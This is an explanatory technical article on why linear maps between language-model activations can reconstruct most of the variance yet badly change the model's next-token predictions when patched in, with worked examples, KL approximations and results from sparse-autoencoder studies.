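# Why a Representation Map with High Reconstruction Accuracy Can Fail When Its Outputs Are Patched into a Model

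## What is a fitted representation map, and how is its accuracy measured?

A representation map is a function that predicts the internal state of one neural network from the internal state of another, or the state at one layer from the state at a different layer. Researchers usually use a simple function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, and fit it on examples for which they know both states. They can check the map by comparing the predicted states with the true ones, or by putting the predicted states into the network, running the rest of its computation, and examining the output. The same map can do well on one check and poorly on the other.

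### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list computed at a layer for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. We can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

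In the notation of Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, one transformer block turns an incoming stream $X$ into an outgoing stream $L$ in two additions:

$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad L = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y)).$$

MHA is multi-head attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters the attention or the MLP. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into the model's output, the next-token probability distribution.

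Suppose we cut such a model $g$ after layer $j$, into a first part $g_{\le j}$ and a continuation $g_{>j}$. The continuation's only input is the activations at layer $j$, one vector per position, so two prompts of equal length that produced exactly the same vectors there would get the same output. The continuation can therefore also run on vectors from elsewhere, provided they have the right dimension, and it applies the same arithmetic to them whether or not the first part could have produced them.

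We cannot use those vectors directly from another model, even one of the same width. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because we could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The 300th number in one model's stream therefore has no particular relation to the 300th number in another's, so a map has to translate between the two coordinate systems.

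### Fitting an affine map

An affine map takes a source activation $h$ to a predicted target activation

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant vector, often called the bias. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, work with small language models whose streams have 1,152 numbers (Gemma-3) and 2,048 numbers (Llama-3.2, among others). A map from the first to the second has about 2.4 million entries in $W$ and another 2,048 in $b$. However well we choose them, its outputs fill at most a flat 1,152-dimensional slice of the 2,048-dimensional target space.

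We fit the map to pairs of activations $(h_i, y_i)$, which we collect by running both models on the same prompts. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, record only the final token of each prompt, because in these models only that position has access to the whole prompt. Other researchers record many positions per text. This takes more care when the two models split text into tokens differently, since position 12 in one model may not cover the same characters as position 12 in the other. Ognev and colleagues extend a window in each token sequence until all the windows cover the same text, then record the activation at each window's last token.

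Least squares picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the total squared error over the $N$ pairs,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W h_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

The problem has an exact solution. Subtract the average source activation $\bar h$ from every $h_i$ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $H$; do the same with the targets to get $Y$. (This $Y$ has nothing to do with the one in the block equations.) Then

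$$W^{\top} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}Y, \qquad b = \bar y - W\bar h .$$

So the bias takes care of the averages and the matrix only has to predict departures from them.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on the squared entries of the matrix, which changes the solution to

$$W^{\top} = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}Y .$$

In a direction where the source activations vary with strength $s$ (a singular value of $H$), least squares multiplies by $1/s$ and ridge by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$. These factors are almost equal when $s$ is large. When $s$ is tiny, the least-squares factor becomes very large, so noise in a direction the data barely cover can dominate the fit, while the ridge factor shrinks towards zero. This matters in practice for transformer activations, since *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), which fits linear stand-ins for MLP layers in this way, reports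 a typical ratio of $10^7$ to $10^8$ between the largest and smallest singular values. Ridge also gives a solution when there are fewer pairs than source dimensions and $H^{\top}H$ therefore has no inverse.

People fit such maps for three main purposes. The first is to compare two models. If a sufficiently simple map can convert one model's activations into the other's, the argument goes, the two encode information in similar ways. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits affine maps between language models partly for this reason. The second purpose is to reuse a tool built for one model on another, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads some property off an activation) or a steering vector (a direction added to an activation to change behaviour). For example, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) maps a steering vector from a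 Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into related models with up to 235 billion. The third purpose is compression. Shopkhoev and colleagues delete a run of consecutive transformer blocks and fit a single matrix to replace them, while *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes fitting a separate linear map for each removed layer.

Unlike the other purposes, reusing steering vectors requires only the map's matrix. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant $b$ cancels. Chen and colleagues apply only the matrix to their vectors, as does Vitenko.

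### Measures that compare the vectors

In the scores below, $y_i$ is the true target activation on example $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the mapped activation, $\bar y$ is the average target activation, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. All of these scores are meaningful only when computed on examples not used to fit the map.

The most common score is $R^2$, and it comes in two forms that people often fail to tell apart. The pooled form adds up the squared error over all dimensions before dividing:

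$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2}.$$

The accuracy score is the share of the target activations' variance that the map accounts for. A perfect map scores 1, a map that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a map that does worse than that scores below 0. Ognev and colleagues report this quantity as the fraction of variance explained.

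The other form computes a separate $R^2$ for each dimension $k$ and takes the plain average:

$$R^2_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_{ik} - \hat y_{ik})^2}{\sum_i (y_{ik} - \bar y_k)^2}\right).$$

This version averages the map's R² across coordinates, weighting each coordinate equally. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* returns it by default. The option "variance_weighted" instead weights each coordinate by its variance, which gives the pooled form.

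Pooled $R^2$ and the average of the per-dimension $R^2$ values can differ greatly. Suppose a target has two dimensions, with variances 99 and 1, and a map predicts the first perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second. Pooled $R^2$ is 0.99 and the average is 0.5. For a residual stream, pooled $R^2$ has the advantage that it doesn't change when the axes are rotated, whereas the average depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. However, a few high-variance directions can almost entirely determine the pooled score.

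Papers also calculate error in different ways that are not apparent from the symbol $R^2$. Vitenko scales the true and rebuilt activations to unit length before computing the pooled form, so errors in length do not affect the score. Ognev and colleagues use the centred formula for evaluation but train on squared error divided by $\lVert y_i\rVert^2$, without subtracting the mean. A map that always outputs the mean can therefore have a fairly low training error if the mean is large.

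Mean squared error is the numerator of pooled $R^2$, averaged over examples and dimensions:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference per coordinate between the map's output and the target activation. It depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so an MSE of 0.1 may indicate an excellent map for one layer and a useless one for another.

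Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(\hat y_i, y_i) = \frac{\hat y_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert \hat y_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the predicted and target activations point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. Cosine similarity is computed without subtracting the mean, so it can greatly overstate a map's accuracy. Suppose every target activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the fixed vector and averages to zero over the data. A map that always returns the fixed vector gets a cosine of 0.95 on every example, but its pooled $R^2$ is 0.

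### Patching the mapped vector into the model

None of these scores involves the continuation. To find out what the target model computes from a mapped activation, one has to put the activation there. Patching is the general name for replacing an activation in the middle of a run. In the usual version, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out, the replacement comes from the same model on a different prompt: run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an activation, write it over the corresponding one while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and see how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, generalise the operation so that the activation may come from another model and pass through a mapping function on the way. The test of a representation map is a special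 case of theirs, with the same prompt on both sides:

1. Run the target model on a prompt without interference and save its next-token distribution, the clean distribution.
2. Run the source model on the same prompt and record its activation $h$ at the source layer.
3. Compute $\hat y = Wh + b$.
4. Run the target model on the prompt again and stop at the target layer.
5. Overwrite the activation there with $\hat y$.
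6. Let the continuation run to the end, and compare the resulting (patched) distribution with the clean one.

The procedure is the same when the map connects two layers of a single model, except that this model is both the source and the target.

In the Louvre example, the model itself produced the inserted vector while processing a real sentence. A mapped activation may instead be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the target model computes on ordinary text. The continuation then runs on a kind of input it never received in training.

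The test is also harder when the experimenter overwrites the activations at all positions rather than only the last. If only the last token's activation is overwritten, attention in the later layers can still use the original activations at every earlier position, which may restore some of the information the map lost.

### Measures that compare the behaviour

Cross-entropy scores a model's predictions against the text itself. If $x_{i+1}$ is the token that actually comes next after position $i$, and $p$ the model's distribution at that position,

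$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

Cross-entropy is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Its exponential is called perplexity. A cross-entropy of 2.4 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. The damage from a patch is the cross-entropy with the patch minus the cross-entropy without it.

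Many papers rescale that damage. Ognev and colleagues report cross-entropy recovered,

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the ablated run has the dataset's mean activation in place of the real one. A value of 1 means no loss in cross-entropy, and 0 means that the patch was worth no more than the mean vector. The baseline does a good deal of work in this fraction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) favours the mean activation because it isolates more cleanly how well a reconstruction recovers what is specific to each token. The mean is also a harder baseline to beat, since it already reproduces the most common features. Even so, a score close to 1 can hide a substantial loss: with a clean cross-entropy of 2.4, an ablated one of 10.4 and a patched one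 of 2.8, the fraction recovered is 0.95, yet perplexity has risen by about half.

KL divergence leaves the true next token out of it and compares the two distributions directly, over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_v p_{\text{clean}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(v)}{p_{\text{patched}}(v)}.$$

KL divergence measures how far the patch has moved the model's prediction, in nats, with 0 for identical distributions. If a patch changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50/50 to 90/10, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. Patching can make the model a little better on some tokens and worse on others, and these changes cancel in an average cross-entropy but not in an average KL, because KL is never negative at any position. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes KL as tracking the full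 output distribution, while other patching metrics follow only the correct or incorrect answer. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that KL also picks up variation that may not be of interest. It is still the most direct of these measures of causal fidelity, which is whether the target behaves as it does with its own activation.

### Stitching two networks together

If the mapped vectors replace the target's activations at every position, the target's first part no longer affects the output. The result is a new network, $g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$, which runs the source $f$ through layer $i$, applies the map $T$, and continues with the target $g$ after layer $j$. Building such a network is called model stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) studies it in image classifiers, where the usual score is the stitched network's accuracy relative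 to the intact target's.

They distinguish two ways of finding $T$. Direct matching fits the map to minimise the distance between its outputs and the true target activations, which for an affine map is the least-squares problem above. Task-loss matching freezes both half-networks and trains only the map by gradient descent to minimise the stitched network's task loss. This objective doesn't measure how closely the mapped vectors resemble the target's own, so a low task loss doesn't show that they do.

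$R^2$, mean squared error and cosine similarity measure how closely a map's output matches the target vector, while cross-entropy, KL divergence and stitched accuracy measure how the model performs when it uses that output. The first group takes little compute, since one set of stored activations is enough to score any number of maps, but most of the claims people want to make about a map require the second. It is still unclear how well a good score in one group predicts a good score in the other. The first case to explain is a map that predicts almost all of the variance but still severely degrades the model's output.

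## Why can a small reconstruction error change the output a lot?

A map can reconstruct most of the variance and still miss the part that determines the output. An example with two coordinates shows how.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability, and the second, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$. The continuation does not use $x_1$. It chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by $4x_2$, so when $x_2 = 1$ the favoured token has probability $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.982$.

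The variances are 100 and 1, which makes 101 in total. Take a map that predicts $x_1$ perfectly and always returns 0 for $x_2$. Its squared error is 1 on every example, so its pooled $R^2$ is $1 - 1/101 = 0.990$. Where the true activation is $(10, 1)$ it returns $(10, 0)$, a cosine of $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$. But once we patch that vector in, the logit difference is 0 and the probability drops from 0.982 to 0.5. The damage is

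$$0.982\,\ln\frac{0.982}{0.5} + 0.018\,\ln\frac{0.018}{0.5} \approx 0.60 \text{ nats}.$$

The patched model performs no better than chance. A map that instead reconstructs $x_2$ correctly and returns 0 for $x_1$ does not change the output.

| Map | Pooled R² | R² averaged over coordinates | Cosine | Probability of favoured token | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ correct | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
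| Only $x_2$ correct | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0 |

Pooled $R^2$ and cosine rank the two maps in the wrong order, and the averaged $R^2$ can't tell them apart.

### The KL divergence caused by a small error

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let $y$ be the true activation, $y + \delta$ the mapped one, $z$ the logits the continuation computes from $y$, and $\Delta z$ the change in those logits that the error $\delta$ causes. Write $A(z) = \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, so that $\log p_v = z_v - A(z)$. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

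$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p') = A(z+\Delta z) - A(z) - \sum_v p_v\,\Delta z_v .$$

The gradient of $A$ is $p$ itself, so the first-order part of $A(z+\Delta z) - A(z)$ cancels against the last term. The leading term that remains comes from the second derivative of $A$, which is the matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta z^{\top} F\,\Delta z .$$

For a small error, $\Delta z \approx J\delta$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, the table of derivatives with one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of the activation. Therefore

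$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} F J .$$

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, both derive this formula. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why a linear approximation of the continuation is enough at second order. KL is at its minimum when there is no error, so its gradient there is zero. The term containing the network's curvature is multiplied by that gradient, so it vanishes.

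The quantity $\Delta z^{\top}F\Delta z$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. An error that raises every logit by the same amount adds nothing to this variance, and one that only reorders tokens with negligible probability adds almost nothing.

Now average over many examples. Assume for simplicity that $G$ is the same for all of them and that the errors average to zero, and let $\Sigma_\delta$ and $\Sigma_y$ be the covariance matrices of the errors and of the activations. Then

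$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\delta)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_y)}, \qquad \text{average KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(G\,\Sigma_\delta).$$

$R^2$ weights squared error equally in every direction, so how much a map can gain in $R^2$ by predicting a direction depends only on that direction's variance. The KL formula weights squared error in each direction by the continuation's sensitivity to that direction, and it doesn't include the variance of the activations.

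A high $R^2$ can therefore occur alongside a high KL even when all directions are equally sensitive. If $G$ is a constant $g$ times the identity, the average KL is about $\tfrac12\,g\,(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_y)$. An $R^2$ of 0.99 may then be harmless at a layer where the activations vary little but change the output drastically at a layer where they vary a lot.

In practice, the output is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others, at least for any one input. Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted KL closely tracked the observed KL. Most of the sensitivity lay in a few directions. The effective number of directions, which discounts those with small eigenvalues, had a median between 23 and 47 depending on the model, about 1% of the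 stream's width. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has a 768-dimensional stream. At layer 3 the median effective number, by a slightly different definition, was 18. The formula therefore gives at least 40 times as much KL for an error along the most sensitive direction there as for an error of the same length in an average direction.

### Where the approximation breaks

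The error in the two-coordinate example is already too large for the formula to be accurate. The only non-zero entry of $G$ is $16\,p(1-p) = 0.283$, so the formula predicts 0.14 nats for an error of 1 in $x_2$, less than a quarter of the true figure. At $p = 0.982$ the softmax is nearly saturated and barely responds to small changes, but the error moves the model to $p = 0.5$, where $p(1-p)$ is 14 times larger. If the map had returned 0.9 for $x_2$ instead of 0, the prediction (0.0014 nats) would have been close to the true figure (0.0016). The formula can therefore badly understate the effect of a large error that removes the model's confidence.

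The part of the model after the patch also has thresholds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that as an early activation is moved gradually from one prompt's value to another's, the output hardly changes at first, then changes sharply at a boundary. These boundaries get sharper with more training and in larger models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found similar plateaus in six models when they rotated early activations towards chosen directions without changing their length. By their KL measure, the output was up to about 70 times as sensitive to the most responsive directions as to the least responsive ones.

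They also tested whether the response had the shape of a quadratic form, which would give a fitted exponent of 2. The exponent was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for directions that separate one concept from another, such as male from female. The higher exponent means that a push along one such concept direction had more effect than an equal push split between two. This may be part of the reason the formula worked so well for Shafran and Geva, whose test used random directions. A fitted map's errors may not be random, so I wouldn't assume the formula is as accurate for those errors.

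The formula seems more reliable for ranking errors by how much they change the output than for predicting the size of that change in nats. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula's value is guaranteed to be accurate, then test the formula in a small synthetic model with steps typically 80 to 1,200 times longer than that radius. The formula's prediction of which direction needs the smallest step to produce a given change still matched the true direction almost perfectly, with a median cosine of at least 0.997.

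### Variance and sensitivity in trained models

The example would be a curiosity if trained models kept everything they use in high-variance directions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this in GPT-2 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in order. Keeping the top $k$ of them gives the highest pooled $R^2$ that any linear reconstruction of rank $k$ can reach. Salfati applied this projection in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity:

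| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Perplexity tripled even though the reconstruction's $R^2$ was about 0.999. The projection covers several blocks, so a single patch would presumably raise perplexity less. However, this reconstruction has an advantage over a fitted map because it starts from the true activation and only discards part of it.

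Salfati describes a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. In a separate test, Salfati added a little noise along each principal direction and found that, averaged over many tokens, GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to all 768. This is compatible with the finding that sensitivity lies in a few dozen directions if those directions change with context, as Shafran and Geva found in their models. Averaging over contexts would then spread the sensitivity across all the directions, and no fixed set of them would be safe to discard.

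Some evidence does suggest that high-variance directions often matter. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the MLP layers amplify or shrink different directions and found that this gain rises with variance, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88 over all directions tested. MLP gain isn't the same as effect on the output, but I'd expect a map with an $R^2$ of 0.3 to miss a lot. However, a map can have a high $R^2$ and still get many low-variance directions wrong. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that information is spread over many such directions, and that scrambling them immediately redirects the model's continuation.

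### Large means and huge coordinates

A few numbers in a transformer's activations are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in LLaMA2-7B's hidden state for a short sentence are massive. The largest is around 2,500, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These massive values always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

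These values can make a poor map look good. Suppose that in texts of 1,000 tokens, one coordinate is 2,500 at the first token and near 0 everywhere else, while the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The large coordinate contributes a variance of about 6,200, and all the others together contribute about 1,000. A map that only detects the start of a text, and returns an average vector at every other position, has a pooled $R^2$ of 0.86 without any information about the text's content. A similar effect may explain why two directions held 90% of the variance in Salfati's GPT-2 data, since Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models with massive activations at the first token. Recording only the last token of each prompt mostly avoids the problem.

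Massive activations also show that a large error can be harmless. Sun and colleagues replaced these few activations with their average values. The largest varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it gives an average squared error about 20 times the combined variance of all the ordinary coordinates in the example above. Perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47, but the model collapsed when they set the same activations to zero.

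Cosine similarity can be distorted in a similar way. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, dominated the cosine between tokens in four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT. In layer 11 of XLNet, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine of 0.981, and one coordinate contributed more than 99% of that value. A map that always returned the average direction would score $\sqrt{0.981} \approx 0.99$ there. The effect also appears in newer models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) got cosines near 1.000 even for random word pairs until he left out the first token.

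Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence. The coordinates that contributed most to cosine were not the ones that most affected the model's behaviour, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. They propose standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the inflation, and anyone who reports a cosine should probably do it. But the standardised cosine still doesn't measure causal fidelity, because it weights all coordinates equally, regardless of which ones the continuation uses. In the two-coordinate example, it is 0.71 for both maps.

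### Shrinkage of weak directions

Regression tends to concentrate its errors in low-variance directions. If the source activation in the earlier two-coordinate example is an exact copy of the target, a perfect map exists. But ridge regression on $N$ examples with penalty $\lambda = N$ gives a map that multiplies $x_1$ by $100/101$ and $x_2$ by $1/2$. Pooled $R^2$ is 0.997, yet the logit difference halves, the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88, and the KL divergence is 0.07 nats.

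Ordinary least squares does the same when the source is noisy. If the source holds each coordinate plus independent noise of variance 1, the best multipliers are again $100/101$ and $1/2$. The noise is small relative to $x_1$ but as large as $x_2$, so the map that minimises squared error shrinks its prediction of $x_2$ much further towards the mean. On the data used for fitting, the variance of the predictions for coordinate $k$ is exactly $R^2_k$ times that coordinate's true variance, where $R^2_k$ is the score for that coordinate alone. The map's output is therefore nearly constant in any coordinate that the source predicts poorly.

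That constant may be a value the target never produces. In the example, $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, so predicting the midpoint, 0, gives an off-distribution activation.

Hedging still does less damage than a confident mistake. A map that returned $-1$ where $x_2$ is $+1$ would do 3.9 nats of damage instead of 0.60, even though its pooled $R^2$ would still be 0.96. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* likewise reports that, in real models, weakening the low-variance part of the residual stream did far less harm than rotating it.

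The ridge penalty may not be the main cause. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) fits ridge maps between the attention keys and values that related models store for each token. Varying $\lambda$ over four orders of magnitude had little effect until it reached 1, where performance collapsed. I therefore think a small penalty is a less likely cause than information missing from the source, which tuning $\lambda$ can't restore.

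### Normalisation and attention

Two operations inside each block can enlarge an error. Many current models use a form of layer normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. To first order, an error $\delta$ in an activation $y$ becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert y\rVert}\,\delta_{\perp},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the error perpendicular to $y$. An error of a given size therefore has more effect on a short activation than on a long one. The part of the error along $y$ vanishes from the block's input, but it isn't gone. As Wang and colleagues point out, the residual connection carries the unnormalised vector past the block. If a map's outputs are too short, each later block's addition then makes up a larger share of the stream than it should.

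Normalisation also helps to explain the odd behaviour of massive activations. If one coordinate is 2,500 and the other 4,095 are around 0.5, the root mean square is 39. Dividing by it makes the large coordinate 64 and the others about 0.013. If a map returns 2,000 for the large coordinate, it is still 64 after normalisation. If the map returns 0, the other coordinates end up near 1, about 80 times too large, and the block receives a very different vector.

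The later layers depend on that vector being nearly constant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, almost fixed vectors, and how these vectors make attention sinks possible. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. When Cárdenas Piepereit injected a mapped activation at the first position, it destroyed the attention mechanism for the rest of the generation, so he had to move the injection to the last position of a longer prompt.

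Attention can also magnify ordinary errors. A head gives each earlier token a score and passes the scores through a softmax, so adding 2 to one score multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Two tokens with scores of 10 and 9 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an error raises the lower score by 2, the weights swap and the head copies most of its information from the wrong token. Whether an error in a key has this effect depends on the queries multiplied with that key, which is why Heo and colleagues also weight errors by the target's attention.

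### Errors at many positions and layers

When an experimenter replaces the activations at every position, the error in the final logits is, to first order, a sum over positions, $\sum_t J_t\delta_t$. The size of this sum depends on whether its terms reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and each of 100 positions shifts their logit difference by 0.05. One such shift alone raises the expected loss by 0.0003 nats. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total of 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.03 nats. If all the shifts have the same sign, they total 5 and raise the loss by 1.8 nats.

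Shrinkage can easily produce similar errors across positions. If a weak direction marks the text as French and the map pulls the activation's component along that direction towards the mean, the error is similar at every token of a French text. Attention roughly averages over positions, which can't remove a shared error, and no earlier position has a clean activation to compensate for it.

Errors also build up across layers when several parts of a model are replaced with fitted maps. Salfati used ridge regression to predict what a block adds to the residual stream. In Mistral 7B, the fit for the last block had an $R^2$ of 0.93, and replacing that block alone raised perplexity by only 1.71. But when he replaced five blocks one after another, the $R^2$ of the fits dropped from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. The residual connections carry each replacement's error forward, and the next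 replacement adds its own error to it. Each replacement also changes the activations that later blocks receive, and the blocks were harder to approximate with a linear map on those changed activations.

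## Are a fitted map's errors worse than random errors of the same size?

Since the effect of an error depends on its direction, a fitted map's errors could do more or less damage than random errors of the same length. This is hard to test with a map between two models, because the models may encode different things, and the effects of that difference are hard to separate from those of a poor fit. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce a single model's activations.

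A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers train SAEs to minimise squared error while keeping few latents active, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. Like a least-squares map, an SAE is fitted to be close to the true activation, though it isn't affine. The source and the target are the same vector, so a perfect map exists, and errors come only from the sparsity requirement and imperfect training.

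### Equal distance, unequal effect

In 2024 Wes Gurnee made this comparison using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with 32 latents per dimension. For every activation $x$, Gurnee measured the distance $\varepsilon = \lVert \hat x - x\rVert$ to its reconstruction $\hat x$, then picked a point at the same distance from $x$ in a uniformly random direction. Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens, once with the reconstructions patched in and once with the random points.

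The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because an attention reconstruction replaces one layer's contribution, while a residual-stream reconstruction replaces the summed output of all earlier layers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in work by Marks and colleagues, who kept SAE errors as separate terms in their circuit analysis. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted their model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

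Gurnee matched the distance token by token, so a few enormous activations could not make the errors look small, as they can in pooled scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE for a vision model left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance on the patches that carry ordinary image content.

The damage came from the direction of the SAE reconstructions. They also tend to be too short, but this does not explain the gap. When Gurnee kept the original activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original activation's length made its KL slightly higher.

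Another possible explanation was that the reconstructions' errors reinforced one another across positions, since, unlike the random points' errors, they were not independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one position. All the KL values dropped, but the reconstruction's was still more than twice the random point's at that position.

The results vary widely around these averages. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, while others did far more. Gurnee found no relation between this difference in damage and how common the token was.

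### Choosing a fairer random error

Gurnee called the errors pathological, but also suggested that uniform noise might be a bad baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but occupy only 500 of them, and changes in the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. On average, half of uniform noise's squared length falls in those other 500 dimensions. By the quadratic formula for KL, an equally long error that stays within the occupied dimensions produces about twice the KL. On this simple picture, ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would require GPT-2 Small's output to depend on only about 350 and 170 of its 768 dimensions, respectively.

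A fitted map's errors tend to stay in the occupied region. For an affine map fitted by least squares, this holds exactly on the fitting data, because every output is the mean target activation plus a weighted sum of the targets' deviations from that mean. If the targets lie in a flat subspace, the map's outputs and errors lie in it too. When that subspace is small, uniform noise points mostly outside it.

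Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that moving an activation in a uniform random direction changed GPT-2's output much less than moving it in a random direction drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. They used the second kind of direction as their baseline. Moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output at an even shorter distance than this baseline did.

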